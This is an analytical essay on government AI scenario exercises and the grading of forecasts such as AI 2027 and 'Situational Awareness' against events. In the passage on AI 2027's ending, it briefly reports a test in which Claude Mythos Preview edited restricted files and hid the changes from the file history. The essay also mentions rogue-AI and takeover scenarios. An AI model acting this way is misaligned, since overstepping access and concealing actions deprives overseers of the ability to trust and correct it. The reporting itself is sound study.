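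Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's dangers to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or countering Chinese progress. Those who put safety first would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players' advice also depended on what they meant by AGI and on whether they thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage. A two-hour discussion can't establish who was right about that, but an administration could learn from it that its response to such news would depend on a few beliefs its members may never have compared.

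The players also had no good way to check the technical claims they were given. China's timetable might have been unrealistic, and the company had an obvious interest in announcing success. The players wanted the government to be able to judge for itself how advanced AI was at home and abroad.

In the third exercise, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants in all. Two of the main questions were whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or transforms them, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

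The request for early detection of new diseases is easier to justify than much of the Robot Insurgency list. Early detection would be useful in a natural outbreak, even if AI never designs a dangerous virus. The Robot Insurgency players asked for research into the motives and psychology of a rogue AI, which would be of little use in any other emergency. Ten sessions are also better than four for ruling out results peculiar to one group. But all ten used the same scenario, and people who have just spent an hour on a runaway virus will naturally want better ways to detect one.

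Who takes part in an exercise also matters. NTI (2025), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, held its own exercise on AI and biology at the Munich Security Conference, with senior figures from governments, companies and universities in several countries. NTI is particularly concerned about international institutions, and considers the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, too weak and slow to manage the danger. A committee that advises one president might give less thought to a treaty body.

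### Three cabinets and a national champion

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND Europe used the Day After format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. It ran one session in each country, and the participants were 15 to 20 senior officials, who played cabinet members. RAND Europe worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and they based the scenario on the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

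In the scenario, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, which gives ministers some influence over the company. But they are reluctant to use it, because acting against the company would mean admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Ministers lose the influence they had because they can't supervise everyone who downloads a copy.

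The players spent much of their time debating what kind of event they were facing, because no one had agreed beforehand when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis. They didn't know how exposed their countries' infrastructure was. To judge the model's risks, they had to rely on its developer, which could choose what to tell them. The American players of Two Moonshots had much the same problem, so the problem does not seem specific to one country's institutions or one script.

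A missing threshold is easy to fix. For example, a ministry could decide now to call a cabinet meeting if AI-enabled attacks close a certain number of hospitals within a day. The number might be wrong, but officials could correct it later, and they would spend less of the first day of a crisis arguing about whether the situation was serious enough to count as one.

### What Congress has asked for

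American lawmakers have also told the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence policy act, requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. An earlier Senate bill called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The final name is broader, but the committee must still write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that approach or achieve AGI.

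The act requires the committee to meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part, and the mandate expires at the end of that year. Congress asked for an analysis of where AI is heading and how adversaries might use it, but did not require any scenario exercises. That could be a serious omission, because the Robot Insurgency players discovered that they had no plan for a selective shutdown when they tried to order one, and a committee could miss the same gap while studying forecasts of AI progress.

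Four weeks before the committee was due to be set up, Senator Jim Banks (2026), in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.–China AI Strategy*, asked the defence secretary for a briefing on the department's plans for it. Banks argued, as Chorev and Predd had, that nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow and that the department should prepare for several possibilities. Most of the topics he suggested concern China, such as whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese data centre from its power use, cooling or chip supply. An exercise can show that officials need such information, but only intelligence work can provide it. The January report should show outsiders how the committee has approached its task and whether it chose to use scenarios without being ordered to.

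In June 2026 Harrigan, a congressman from North Carolina, proposed requiring the Pentagon to run exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI). His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyberattack, research and self-improvement. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer would run classified and unclassified exercises on how such systems could cause a crisis, endanger existing military plans or create opportunities. The officer would then write response plans, including how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters, and would look for gaps in the Pentagon's legal powers, staff and relationships.

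This sequence uses exercises well. RAND's players listed many things they lacked, but those lists change nothing until someone is responsible for acting on them. Harrigan also wanted a plan, within a year, for incorporating the findings into the military's contingency plans. He offered the amendment to the defence bill for 2027, and it binds the Pentagon only if Congress enacts it.

### Novelists and officers

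Some armed forces have worked with professional storytellers. In 2019 France's defence ministry announced Red Team Défense, in which science fiction writers and illustrators, alongside scientists and military staff, imagined threats the country might face between 2030 and 2060. Université PSL in Paris ran the programme for the ministry. One published story features a pirate nation that grew out of communities displaced by climate change, while some of the other work was kept secret by the ministry.

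In 2023, Britain's Ministry of Defence published *Stories from Tomorrow*, a collection of short stories by August Cole and P. W. Singer about new technology. The two Americans promote what they call "fictional intelligence", fiction that takes its technologies and trends from research. Their novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015), about a war between the United States and China, has hundreds of endnotes, so officers can check whether a weapon in the story exists or is under development.

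Technical checking of this kind covers only part of a story. An endnote can show that a drone exists, but the plot also depends on a government deciding to use it to start a war, and an endnote cannot show that a government would. Scientific advisers can remove impossible technology from a draft more easily than they can correct implausible politics.

Fiction can reach thousands of officers, compared with about 13 people in a Day After session, but its readers don't have to make any decisions. An officer may enjoy a story and remember it for years without changing a plan. To measure a story's effect, a ministry could give it to one planning team and a plain briefing with the same facts to a similar team, then count the flaws each team finds in an existing plan.

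## What does it mean to ground a scenario in current research?

Endnotes like those in *Ghost Fleet* can show that a weapon exists. An AI scenario is harder to document because nobody has yet built its most important systems. Its author has to establish where AI stands today, how fast it is improving, what would make the improvement continue or speed up, and what the world would look like at the end. Research can support all four, but there is usually less evidence for each than for the one before it.

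*AI 2027* is a good case to test because Kokotajlo and colleagues published much of their reasoning in supplements to the story. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement behind the story's dates, estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per engineer on 5% of its computing power. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and most of the later plot depends on it.

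### Starting from 15 minutes

Lifland and Jurkovic began with METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. METR had timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and given the same tasks to AI systems. Claude's time horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks that took those people 15 minutes. This is good grounding because an outside group took the measurement and published its method.

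The Government Office for Science warns that time horizons describe structured work such as software engineering and do not directly measure performance on messier tasks. They also depend heavily on the success rate required. The office cites a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, at 50% success, while the Forecasting Research Institute's figure for the best system two months later was 1.5 hours, at 80%. Both figures can be right, but a scenario writer who chose the longer one would start three doublings ahead of one who chose the shorter.

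Exam-style tests can mislead more. On a widely used test of expert knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that GPT-4 could also guess a missing answer option 57% of the time. That suggests it may have seen some of the questions in training. A scenario author who relied on the score could therefore mistake memorized answers for expertise.

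### Choosing a rate

METR found that AI time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but about every three and a half months from 2024 onwards. The faster figure comes from only a few models. Lifland and Jurkovic used these trends to estimate a median doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2.5 and 9 months.

They also had to decide what time horizon a superhuman coder would need, which nobody can measure. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work. Lifland's was 10 years on METR's tasks, although he thought six months would be enough on real work timed against the best engineers. The table shows when a steady trend starting in March 2025 would reach each threshold, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

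| Doubling time | Jurkovic: 1.5 months of work | Lifland: 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 4.5 months | Late 2028 | Spring 2031 |
| 7 months | Early 2031 | Autumn 2034 |

All six dates follow from the same 15-minute measurement, but they span more than six years and none falls in 2027. Both forecasters' medians on this method fell in 2027, largely because they allowed for progress to accelerate. They expected AI to speed up AI research. They also thought that, even without that help, each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before, as in the OECD's "Progress Accelerates" scenario. Lifland gave this second kind of acceleration a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%.

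If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one is 10% shorter than the last, the second takes 4.05 months. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months in total (4.5 divided by 0.1), so the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Lifland's 10-year threshold arrives in the spring of 2028 instead of 2031, and a million-year threshold would arrive less than seven months later.

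The most detailed criticism of the model came in 2025 from a computational physicist who had worked through the code, and it focused on this curve. Many curves rise faster than a steady exponential, and each gives a different date. The physicist objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had little evidence for the one they chose, and that they had treated the 10% as exact even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

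Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. But he thought some acceleration was plausible, because moving from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than moving from one-day to ten-day tasks. He also argued that a model limited to well-measured factors would leave out some of the most relevant ones. Even without this acceleration, he put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%.

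Lifland's defence is reasonable for a forecaster, who has to give some answer. But he concedes the critic's main point about grounding, that the data alone did not produce the 2027 date. He had already revised the model in May 2025, and his median on this method moved to 2029. In December, the supplement gained a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

### Where the forecasters parted

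Lifland and Jurkovic's other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that people have also attempted. They fitted a curve to past scores and projected that AI would match the best people on these tasks in 2026. They then listed what such a system would still need before it could replace a company's engineers, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch made their own estimates for the same list.

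| Gap (median months to close) | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Lifland and Jurkovic had better data on task length and on cost and speed than on the other five gaps. Lifland's medians for those two gaps add up to 24.9 months, and FutureSearch's to 26.2. For the other five, Lifland's add up to 17.6 months and FutureSearch's to 48.4. Adding medians gives only a rough comparison, but the forecasters evidently disagreed more about the gaps with less data. This method gave median dates of 2032 for FutureSearch, 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

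FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) attributes the later date to research bottlenecks, commercial incentives at the leading companies, and government intervention. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, an earlier account of the same forecast, mentions a more practical obstacle. Even on a single project, a team of AI agents must decide which approach to try, who does which part and how to combine the results. The earlier account also points out that a forecaster working within a model can easily miss something outside it. Lifland allowed for this too, and his overall median was 2030, two years later than this method gave.

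Both camps have since moved their forecasts earlier in response to new measurements. After time horizons began doubling about every four months, Kokotajlo moved his median date for a similar milestone, the automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One of the FutureSearch forecasters moved from 2032 to 2031. They still disagreed, because faster doubling is weak evidence of how long the unmeasured gaps will take to close.

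### Does AI speed up AI research?

The most important causal step in *AI 2027* comes after the superhuman coder arrives, when the leading company runs about 200,000 copies of its best model and its algorithms improve four times as fast as before. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland call the fourfold figure an "uncertain best guess". They estimate that about half of past progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, so overall progress would be roughly twice as fast.

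The timelines model includes an earlier version of this step, in which AI gradually speeds up research on the way to the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic made a programming mistake in this part of the model. In their example, research halfway to the goal should have run at 1.87 times its normal pace, but the code used 3.06. The error made the median date about nine months earlier.

*AI 2027* had to speculate about most of this when it came out. By late 2026 there was evidence from inside the companies, but it was hard to interpret. In September, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code.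 About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

Anthropic's figure and Google DeepMind's could both be right, because a share of the work is different from a gain in speed. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. Sarma and colleagues add that if each improvement is harder to find than the last, companies may need more and more automation just to maintain the existing rate of progress.

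The evidence on coding alone is just as mixed. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated an average speed-up from AI of four times, while METR found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times in a study of developers. METR thinks its result is too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The staff estimates may well be too high, since experienced developers in an earlier METR trial believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

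These differences lead to very different forecasts when extrapolated. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently doubled engineers' speed, that the gain above normal speed was itself doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On those assumptions, the automated coder is about 21 months away. Replacing his starting figure with the Anthropic survey's gives 13 months, and using METR's lowest gives 44. The evidence now supports the direction of this causal step, but the evidence on its size is too weak to date anything that comes after it.

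### The ending

In the later chapters of *AI 2027*, superhuman systems have their own goals, and the outcome for humanity depends on those goals. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their account of what happens inside such systems is partly speculation. Nobody can determine a large neural network's goals by inspecting its internals, so researchers have to infer them from its behaviour.

Some observed behaviour makes the ending easier to take seriously. FutureSearch describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a way to edit restricted files and then, without anyone asking it to, hid the changes from the file history. This shows that one of the many steps leading to the ending is possible, but it is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do if it ran a country's critical infrastructure.

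The evidence for Take-Off, the most extreme of the British scenarios, becomes sparse even sooner. The scenario starts from solid facts, including METR's time horizons, which grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. After that, the Government Office for Science says that progress accelerates because AI automates AI research, but it gives no rate or model for the acceleration. By 2029 in the scenario, the leading systems can pursue goals over any length of time.

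In the neighbouring scenario, Transformation Economy, AI automates a large share of AI research, as it does in Take-Off, but the returns diminish as computing power and good data run short. The office offers no measurement that favours one scenario over the other. That does little harm when officials use the scenarios to test policies, but it would be a serious weakness if anyone used Take-Off to argue that superhuman AI will arrive in 2029.

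### Checking the work

Expert review is the most common check, and both *AI 2027* and the British set went through it. Reviewers can point out steps that look impossible or key facts that are out of date. But they seldom rerun the calculations, and the programming mistake in the timelines model remained after *AI 2027* was reviewed.

Checking a scenario's parts against one another can reveal problems that reviewers miss. The physicist who criticised the timelines model compared its forecast for RE-Bench with the trend in time horizons and found them inconsistent. Lifland accepted this and said it might be better to drop RE-Bench. Agreement between methods is harder to interpret. Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts from time horizons, coding speed and company revenue gave him almost the same date in 2026, and this made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three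 himself, and the update admits that its authors may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

An analyst can also change one assumption at a time and see how much the forecast changes, as in the table of doubling times. This sensitivity analysis needs no new data and quickly shows which judgements affect the forecast most. It requires a published model, which Take-Off does not have.

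Independent replication is much rarer. Sarma and colleagues found that outside researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models of AI progress, look for coding errors or test alternative assumptions. *AI 2027* received more scrutiny than most, but much of it came from the physicist, who did the work in their spare time and received a $500 bounty from the authors. Governments that plan to rely on such models could easily pay for better checking.

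The most convincing check is to wait and see whether predictions come true. *AI 2027* contains several that anyone can score, such as a forecast that coding agents would reach 85% on a standard software test by mid-2025. No one can yet score its predictions about superintelligence, and the record of older forecasts is discouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed forecasts.

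Sarma and colleagues also rate the signals that people commonly use to judge how soon AGI might arrive.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Does not guarantee more capable AI |
| Investment in AI | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and forecasters may share biases |
| Steady gains from more computing power and data | Medium | Could end if methods or tests change |
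| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Experts disagree about how fast AI will spread |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. Even so, two of the high ratings seem generous. According to the review, the companies investing most also make some of the boldest predictions, so their spending does not independently confirm what they say. Forecasters also read one another's work, and can all move in the same direction for the same bad reason. The low ratings are easier to accept. They cover when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do to the economy, which is much of what a finance or labour ministry would want from a scenario.

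### Two futures from the same facts

Even if a scenario passed every one of these checks, the same research can support an opposite story. *AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025. Twelve days later, in "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Sarma and colleagues, whose review drew on comments from both Kokotajlo and Narayanan, use *AI 2027* as their main example of the view that more computing power and AI-assisted research will soon produce AGI. They group Narayanan and Kapoor with the "economic skeptics", who may expect rapid technical progress but think its effects will take decades.

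People who expect slow change point out that American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into large productivity gains. They add that companies have to reorganise, regulators have to approve new uses, somebody has to accept liability, and workers and voters may resist. People who expect fast change reply that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike electricity, could help companies overcome the obstacles to using it.

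New evidence often doesn't settle the dispute. Researchers in Denmark found that AI had barely affected the labour market by early 2024, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But a technology that eventually transforms an economy may also have little effect at first, while companies learn to use it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field may still lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data alone would not end the dispute.

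Some of the disagreement disappears once each side says what it is predicting. One researcher may expect AGI by 2030 and another no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right, because a system can exist for years before most employers use it. But the two accounts still differ, because the decisive events in *AI 2027* happen inside a company that keeps its best models to itself, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent them. The two sides would also have to agree on whether AI research avoids the delays that slow other industries, and Narayanan and Kapoor's historical cases come from factories rather than laboratories that use their own inventions.

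Grounding is still useful despite this objection, because research can rule scenarios out. For example, a scenario written in 2025 in which AI never managed software tasks longer than an hour would already have been proved wrong. But many scenarios remain consistent with the research, and careful sourcing does not make one of them more likely than another that is equally well sourced. An official who reads only *AI 2027* may mistake a judgement about AI research for a finding, and one who reads only Narayanan and Kapoor may make the same mistake about their comparison of AI to electricity.

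Some future evidence would favour one account over the other. If a leading company handed most of its research to AI and its models still improved no faster, the later chapters of *AI 2027* would look much less plausible. If large employers in many industries rebuilt their operations around AI within two or three years, the comparison with electricity would look doubtful.

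## How well have research-grounded AI scenarios matched events?

By December 2026, 20 months after *AI 2027* was published, its authors had checked it against events three times. In February they estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70–90%. In November they concluded that events were five months ahead of the scenario on one crucial measure. AI progress did speed up during the year, but the authors also changed what they counted, so the three results don't form a simple trend.

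### The February grading

Kokotajlo and Lifland did the first check themselves, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction about 2025, they estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario, with 50% meaning half as fast as predicted.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
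| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start on its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The clearest miss was on the software test, where AI made only about a fifth of the predicted gain from a starting score of 72%.

The headline figure of 65% depends on the averaging method. Kokotajlo and Lifland averaged by category, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. They had good reason to reject these higher figures, which would have made their own scenario look better, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would have dominated the result.

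The score on time horizons depended on the version of the prediction used. METR's measurements were running at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the timelines model, but at only 66% of the pace shown on the graph the team originally shared, which contained an error. A strict scorer would probably use the graph, since that is what readers saw in 2025.

The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the second half of the story. A writer at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI's progress, called this the most important component and took the figure to mean that the speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the figure mainly reflected a mistaken starting point. They now believed that AI had helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed, and that this help had since grown about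 as fast as they expected. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means they misjudged the present, which is usually the easiest part of a scenario to ground.

They also graded the story's descriptions and found most of them on pace. The scenario correctly predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but few people would use them much, while coding agents would begin to change their users' professions. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year. Other passages were safer predictions. For example, the authors admit that their account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

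### Two more gradings in 2026

The August check, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, left out predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 software test. That makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but it also removed the worst benchmark miss, so part of the rise from 65% to 70–90% comes from the change in method.

The largest numerical error in August was in public attention to AI, because the survey the authors had chosen showed no increase. AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but questioning a measure only after a prediction misses gives that prediction a second chance to count as correct.

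The AI Futures Project was more critical of the chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. It found no sign of this. It also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the security level the scenario gives its leading company. However, the scenario put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, close to the gap of about seven months in the analysis the project consulted.

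On 5 November, METR published an investigation of Anthropic, estimating that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. Because better algorithms account for only about half of progress, that would speed up overall progress roughly 1.4 times. By this measure, AI was speeding up progress more than it did in the scenario.

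The authors had not expected this either. Their August model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive.

The "five months ahead" result is the least secure of the three. It concerns one company, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. At the bottom of METR's range, AI would be speeding up research by a factor of only about 1.2, and events would still be behind the scenario. In the estimate's favour, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

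### The moving dates

The authors' forecasts moved later and then earlier. The dates below combine figures from their updates, FutureSearch and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
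| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

The rows don't all refer to the same event. The 2026 forecasts up to April are for the automation of coding, while November's are for a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build. The November dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The last change in the forecasts was therefore even larger than it looks.

Lifland's date moved by more than four years between January and November. Good forecasters revise their dates when evidence arrives, but a ministry that had built a programme around any one of these medians would have had to rebuild it within months. Other informed readers of METR's report did not fully adopt the authors' new position. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

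### Outside graders

An AI consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the authors has tracked 53 of the scenario's predictions on a public website. About a year after publication, the tally was 14 confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. Counting the first three groups as successes gives a success rate of 51% (27 of 53), or 87% (27 of 31) if the "emerging" and not yet testable predictions are excluded.

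The consultant noticed that security and political developments were happening earlier than predicted, while most capabilities were coming later. The main security example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities on its own in April 2026. The tracker matches it to Agent-2, a fictional model from early 2027, which puts reality about a year ahead of the story. FutureSearch compares it to Agent-1, a fictional model from late 2025 that becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, which puts reality a few months behind. Both comparisons are fair because the story describes hacking ability at several stages without setting a threshold for any of them.

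FutureSearch's forecasters thought *AI 2027* was far-fetched when they worked on its timelines, which makes their later judgement that parts of it were "scarily close" to reality somewhat more credible. In the scenario, a fictional company limits its best model to a small group, and Anthropic restricted Mythos to about 40 organisations. The Pentagon also began contracting directly with leading AI companies, as it does in the scenario. But FutureSearch noted that China, which has a major role in the scenario, had played little part in actual events.

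One parallel that FutureSearch draws between the scenario and real events is open to interpretation. In the scenario's chapter for May 2027, the leading company sidelines or fires people sympathetic to AI safety. In February 2026, the US defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused certain Pentagon demands, and a federal judge later blocked the designation. FutureSearch sees the two as similar because in both, a commitment to safety came to look like disloyalty. A stricter grader could call it a miss, because the government acted more than a year early and against a whole company, instead of against individuals inside a favoured one. Nobody had agreed beforehand on a rule for judging such matches, and FutureSearch says it can't measure how many details of a story were right.

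### The 2021 scenario

People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years. He described giant models that handled both text and images, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and attracted enormous hype. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a reader who didn't check the date might take the post for a slightly garbled history.

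Alexander also named three misses. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but the scenario put this in mid-2024. AI became competitive with people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in late 2022 rather than in 2025 as the scenario predicted. The predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen, and Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that such propaganda was less effective than he had feared.

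This is an impressive record for predictions made in 2021, but Alexander, who judged it, was a colleague introducing Kokotajlo's next project. He didn't score the predictions numerically, and his list of three misses doesn't show how many smaller claims failed or were too vague to test.

### "Situational Awareness" after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. It extended trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", then described an arms race with China and a government project to build superintelligence. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades eight of its main claims.

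| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| On track | AI outpaces college graduates at knowledge work; computing power and algorithms keep improving at the expected rate; investment soars |
| Wrong | Open-source models fade, leaving American companies a lasting advantage |
| Open | AGI by 2027; a formal US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 |
| Too early | An intelligence explosion in 2027–29; superintelligence and decisive military advantage in the 2030s |

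The grader argues that the one prediction marked wrong damages more of the essay than its share of the table suggests. Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to guard their models and methods like state secrets so that America would keep its lead. But by mid-2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were only three to six months behind. If rivals can download something nearly as good within half a year, secrecy delays them but does not keep the technology from them for long. One reader objected that the gap was still large enough to fuel an arms race, and the grader conceded that "open source will fade" and "there is no lasting advantage" are separate claims.

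The scorecard also puts AI revenue behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. Later figures in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic above $100 billion by July, and Anthropic's alone at around $65 billion in September. The prediction was almost exactly right if it meant the two companies combined, but far too high if it meant either one alone.

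This grader was more open than most. The grader disclosed an interest in promoting a scorecard website and substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, and stated in advance what would change each verdict. For example, the verdict on open-source AI would return to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models. Setting such rules in advance makes it harder to excuse a favourite prediction later.

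### Can anyone grade the British scenarios?

Nobody can score the UK's 2023 scenarios in the same way, because they have no probabilities and nearly all their claims concern 2030. A set of exploratory scenarios can still fail if events fall outside the range it covers, or if it omits a factor that turns out to matter.

The Government Office for Science effectively ran the second test when it prepared the 2026 set and kept its critical uncertainties almost unchanged. It judged that the list still applied after a large rise in investment, a change in American policy from safety towards growth, and the release of a cheap and capable system by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. But the office was reviewing its own work, and categories as broad as "capability" and "geopolitics" are unlikely to become outdated.

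The range of scenarios has matched events less well at its lower end. In 2023 the Government Office for Science's low outcome for capability in 2030 was an AI that responded to requests under human oversight. By 2026 the office was describing agents that plan and carry out long tasks with minimal human help. In "AI Disappoints", one of its original five scenarios, progress slows and investors look for the next big thing. Investors could still lose interest before 2030, but the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. "Slow Burn", the weakest scenario in the new set, starts from a much higher level.

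The office had warned that parts of the first set might soon become outdated, and the year and a half between writing and publication made this worse. One of the office's broader findings in that set, that a few large companies would probably dominate the most advanced AI for the next few years, has held so far. The office also said that highly capable open-source systems "could" emerge. They did, but the word "could" meant that the prediction would not have been wrong if they hadn't.

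### Late, early or wrong

The predictions about the software-test score, the $500 billion valuation, the chip controls and the Diplomacy result were wrong only about timing, because changing the date makes each of them right. The predictions that propaganda would spread, that open models would fade and that the leading company would have a head start of three to nine months were wrong about more than timing, because no date within the period would make them right. China's centralised AI effort is harder to classify because it could still happen.

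Scenarios have erred on timing in both directions, so a planner can't correct one by adding a standard delay. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario dated chip controls and the Diplomacy result too late, while *AI 2027* dated the software test result too early.

For most government uses, a scenario's errors about what happens do more damage than its errors about when. Suppose a safety agency plans to ask the leading company to pause for three months if a dangerous model appears. If that company is nine months ahead, it can agree and keep its lead. If it is only one month ahead, it would fall behind, so the agency needs a plan that covers several companies at once. If only the year were wrong, the agency could still use its original plan.

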